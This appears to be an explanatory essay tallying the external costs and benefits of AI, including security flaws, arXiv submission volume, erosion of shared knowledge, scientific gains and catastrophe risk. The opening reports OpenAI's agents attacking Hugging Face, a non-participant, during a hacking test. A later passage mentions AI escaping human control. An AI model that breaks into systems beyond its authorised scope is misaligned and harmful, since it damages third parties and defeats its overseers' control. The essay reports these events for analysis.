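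AI systems have also broken into computers without a criminal directing them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face was not a party to the test, so its losses were an external cost, though nobody has published a total.

AI's ability to find security flaws brings both costs and benefits. By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the number they exploit has roughly doubled. Some of those attacks might have happened anyway, using flaws that nobody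 had reported.

Finding a software flaw helps the public if someone fixes it before attackers use it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, which counted 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. Maintainers, some of them unpaid volunteers, have to check each report and write a fix, which every organisation that uses the software then has to install. In a hypothetical case where a million organisations each spend 20 extra hours a year on this at $75 an hour, the cost would be $1.5 billion.

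### Content that others have to sift

AI has also made it easier to write things that other people then have to read. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv's moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described in its announcement as a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

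If a moderator spends ten minutes on each of the roughly 20,000 additional papers, the extra work takes about 3,300 hours a month, or the full-time work of 20 people. Readers probably lose more time than moderators do. But a count of submissions doesn't show how many of the new papers are bad, and good ones are an external benefit. The limit may also keep useful work from readers, since a productive researcher may have to hold back a third paper.

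Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, worked out when cheap content could make everyone worse off. In their model, a buyer's benefit is

benefit = taste for quality × quality − price − β ln(1 + ηD)

Here D is the amount of AI content on the market, η is a scaling factor, and β is how much the clutter bothers people. When AI gets cheaper, prices fall but D rises. Suppose η is 1, the price falls by $2, and D grows from 1 to 7. The last term then grows by 1.39β, so a buyer gains 61 cents if β is 1 but loses 77 cents if β is 2. Zhang and Zhang conclude that above some value of β, cheaper AI content lowers total welfare, because the clutter harms people more than the lower prices help them and drives some of them out of the market.

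This follows almost directly from the assumption that every piece of AI content makes the market worse for all buyers, however good it is. Nobody has estimated β from data, and Zhang and Zhang chose their simulation settings so that some human creators would survive and others wouldn't. Better search tools would lower β, and AI may provide them. Still, the model shows why a market won't solve the problem by itself, since someone who posts another mediocre article loses none of the time that strangers spend scrolling past it. Zhang and Zhang propose taxing the volume of AI content, and arXiv's limit is a cruder way to reduce volume.

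### How good advice can erode shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows how even accurate AI could eventually leave people worse off.

The assumption here is that a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. A doctor needs general knowledge of how a disease works and specific knowledge of her patient. When she works hard on a case, she learns about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. She benefits from knowing more about the patient but gets almost none of the benefit from adding to general knowledge, so she has no reason to take that contribution into account. If an AI system tells her what is wrong with the patient, she has less reason to study the case, and the profession learns less from it.

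General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of it by its precision, X, which changes from one generation to the next according to

next X = 1 ÷ [Σ² + 1 ÷ (X + new learning)]

The constant Σ² measures how fast the world changes. If it is 0.25 and people add 2 units of new learning in each generation, X stays at 2. If they add only 1 unit, X falls to about 1.56. In the model, a person has about an 84% chance of getting the general part of a decision right when X is 2, and about a 79% chance when X is 1.56.

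The table uses this formula with invented values for new learning and for the chance of getting the specific part right. A decision succeeds only if both parts are right.

| | No AI | Good AI advice | Near-perfect AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New learning per generation | 2 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Chance of getting the specific part right | 60% | 70% | 95% |
| Chance of success at first | 51% | 59% | 80% |
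| **Chance of success in the long run** | **51%** | **55%** | **46%** |

Good AI advice leaves people better off even after general knowledge has declined. Near-perfect advice helps far more at first, but people stop learning almost entirely, and their descendants make worse decisions than people without AI did. The table leaves out the effort people save, which is a benefit in both cases.

In the full model, people choose how much to learn, and the result depends on how strongly they respond to incentives. If effort falls by more than 4% when the reward for it falls by 1%, general knowledge can disappear once AI passes a certain level of accuracy. If people respond less strongly, knowledge declines but doesn't disappear at any finite accuracy, though very accurate AI still lowers welfare. A response above 4% is very large, so gradual decline seems more likely than collapse.

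The model's main version also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which already looks wrong for mathematics, where AI is now proving major theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if AI generates some general knowledge itself, the decline can still happen, but some knowledge always survives. There is evidence for part of the mechanism. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites where people had less access to ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that programmers as a group know less as a result. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better ways of sharing what people learn always raise welfare, so making AI less accurate isn't the only response.

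### Benefits to people who never paid

Scientific results can help people who have never used AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months during a wave of AI results. Carollo and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million to resolve. The knowledge mathematicians have gained is already a realised benefit. Any practical use is mostly an expected benefit, and the prize gives little indication of its size. Number theory, for example, had few practical uses for centuries before it became the basis of online payments.

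AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has a free database of over 200 million predicted structures, which biologists use to decide which experiments to run. The time they save is a realised benefit, but most treatments from this research are still only expected, because testing a new drug often takes a decade.

Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anyone who uses the libraries benefits without paying. Valuing the work on each library at the cost of the 20 person-years that human experts once spent verifying a single operating system kernel would greatly overstate the benefit, because these are much smaller jobs and nobody would have paid experts to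 do most of them. Each proof also covers only certain kinds of error. Most of the proofs' benefit is expected rather than realised, because it consists of attacks that won't succeed. The 217 fixed flaws are closer to a realised benefit, at least for organisations that have installed the fixes.

Medical gains go mainly to patients, who are users or customers, so most of them belong under consumer surplus. In the Swedish trial, for example, AI helped to find extra breast cancers. Finding them was a realised benefit for at least some women, but any effect on deaths is still expected. Infectious diseases are different because treating one person protects others. The AI systems that have screened over a million Africans for tuberculosis therefore have an external benefit as well. No one has published how many of these patients other tests would have missed, so the size of that benefit can only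 be illustrated with a hypothetical figure. According to the World Health Organization, a person with active tuberculosis can infect 5 to 15 others in a year. If AI led to treatment for 1,000 people who would otherwise have gone a year without it, it could have prevented 5,000 to 15,000 infections.

### Catastrophe as an expected cost

Some researchers think that AI could kill very large numbers of people, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. No such disaster has happened, so the realised costs don't include one. But an estimate that includes the cures AI may bring must also include these possible disasters, with each gain or loss multiplied by its probability.

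A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the probability of one is low. If the chance had been 1% a year, three years without one would still have been 97% likely.

The table shows the expected cost per year if each life lost counts as $1 million, far less than American regulators use.

| Chance per year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster that kills 1 million people | $1 million | $50 million | $1 billion |
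| Human extinction (8 billion people) | $8 billion | $400 billion | $8 trillion |

The expected cost of human extinction from AI can outweigh all the other costs and benefits. An extinction risk of about 1 in 47,000 a year cancels the $172 billion that American users gain. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among forecasters with excellent records and 3% among experts on the subject. Spread evenly over the period, these estimates equal annual chances of about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,600.

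These estimates can't show whether AI is worth it. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against past cases, and the two groups still differed by a factor of eight after months of discussion. The risk is also unlikely to be spread evenly, and systems already in use may account for only a tiny fraction of it. AI could lower other risks, such as pandemics, so the estimates should use the net change in risk. The dollar value placed on a life is another problem, because economists derive it from what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves. Even at $1 million each, 8 billion lives come to about 70 times the world's yearly income, more than anyone could pay.

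The economist Charles Jones avoids part of this problem by asking how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His model usually supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk, or about $320 billion for the United States, even when it gives no weight to future generations. The result depends on how large the risk is and how much spending would reduce it, and both are guesses. But leaving the risk out amounts to setting it at zero, which is also a guess, and one that few people who study the question would defend.

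### The estimates side by side

The figures below cover different years and places, and some include data centres that have nothing to do with AI, so they can't be added up.

| Item | Best estimate | Who bears the cost or gets the benefit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity charges on the PJM grid | $4.5 billion in the first half of 2026, much of it a transfer | Electricity customers pay, and power plant owners gain | Measured, using a comparison without data centres |
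| Prices of computers and software | 0.4 points on core inflation, mostly a transfer | Consumers pay, and chip makers gain | Measured, with doubtful quality adjustment |
| Climate damage | $9.5 billion a year (range $2.5–26 billion) | People worldwide, many not yet born | Partly measured, partly guessed |
| Air pollution | Over $20 billion a year by about 2030, at the high end | People near data centres and power plants | Guessed, using a model |
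| Water | 17 billion gallons used directly in 2023 | Residents and farmers in dry areas | Use measured, harm unmeasured |
| Fraud | $0.8 billion a year if AI's share is 5% | Victims and banks | Guessed |
| Break-ins by AI agents | None | Companies such as Hugging Face | Unmeasured |
| Fixing flaws that AI finds | $1.5 billion a year | Software maintainers and users | Guessed |
| Low-quality papers | Part of 20,000 extra submissions a month | Moderators and readers | Submissions measured, harm unmeasured |
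| Erosion of shared knowledge | None | Future learners | Unmeasured |
| Mathematical and scientific results | 32 major problems resolved in six months; no value in dollars | Researchers now, possibly everyone later | Results measured, value unmeasured |
| Safer open-source software | 123 libraries with proofs, 217 flaws fixed | Anyone who relies on the software | Work measured, value unmeasured |
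| Tuberculosis infections prevented | 5,000–15,000 if AI led to treatment for 1,000 more people | People close to the patients | Guessed |
| Catastrophe | From almost nothing to trillions of dollars a year | Everyone | Guessed |
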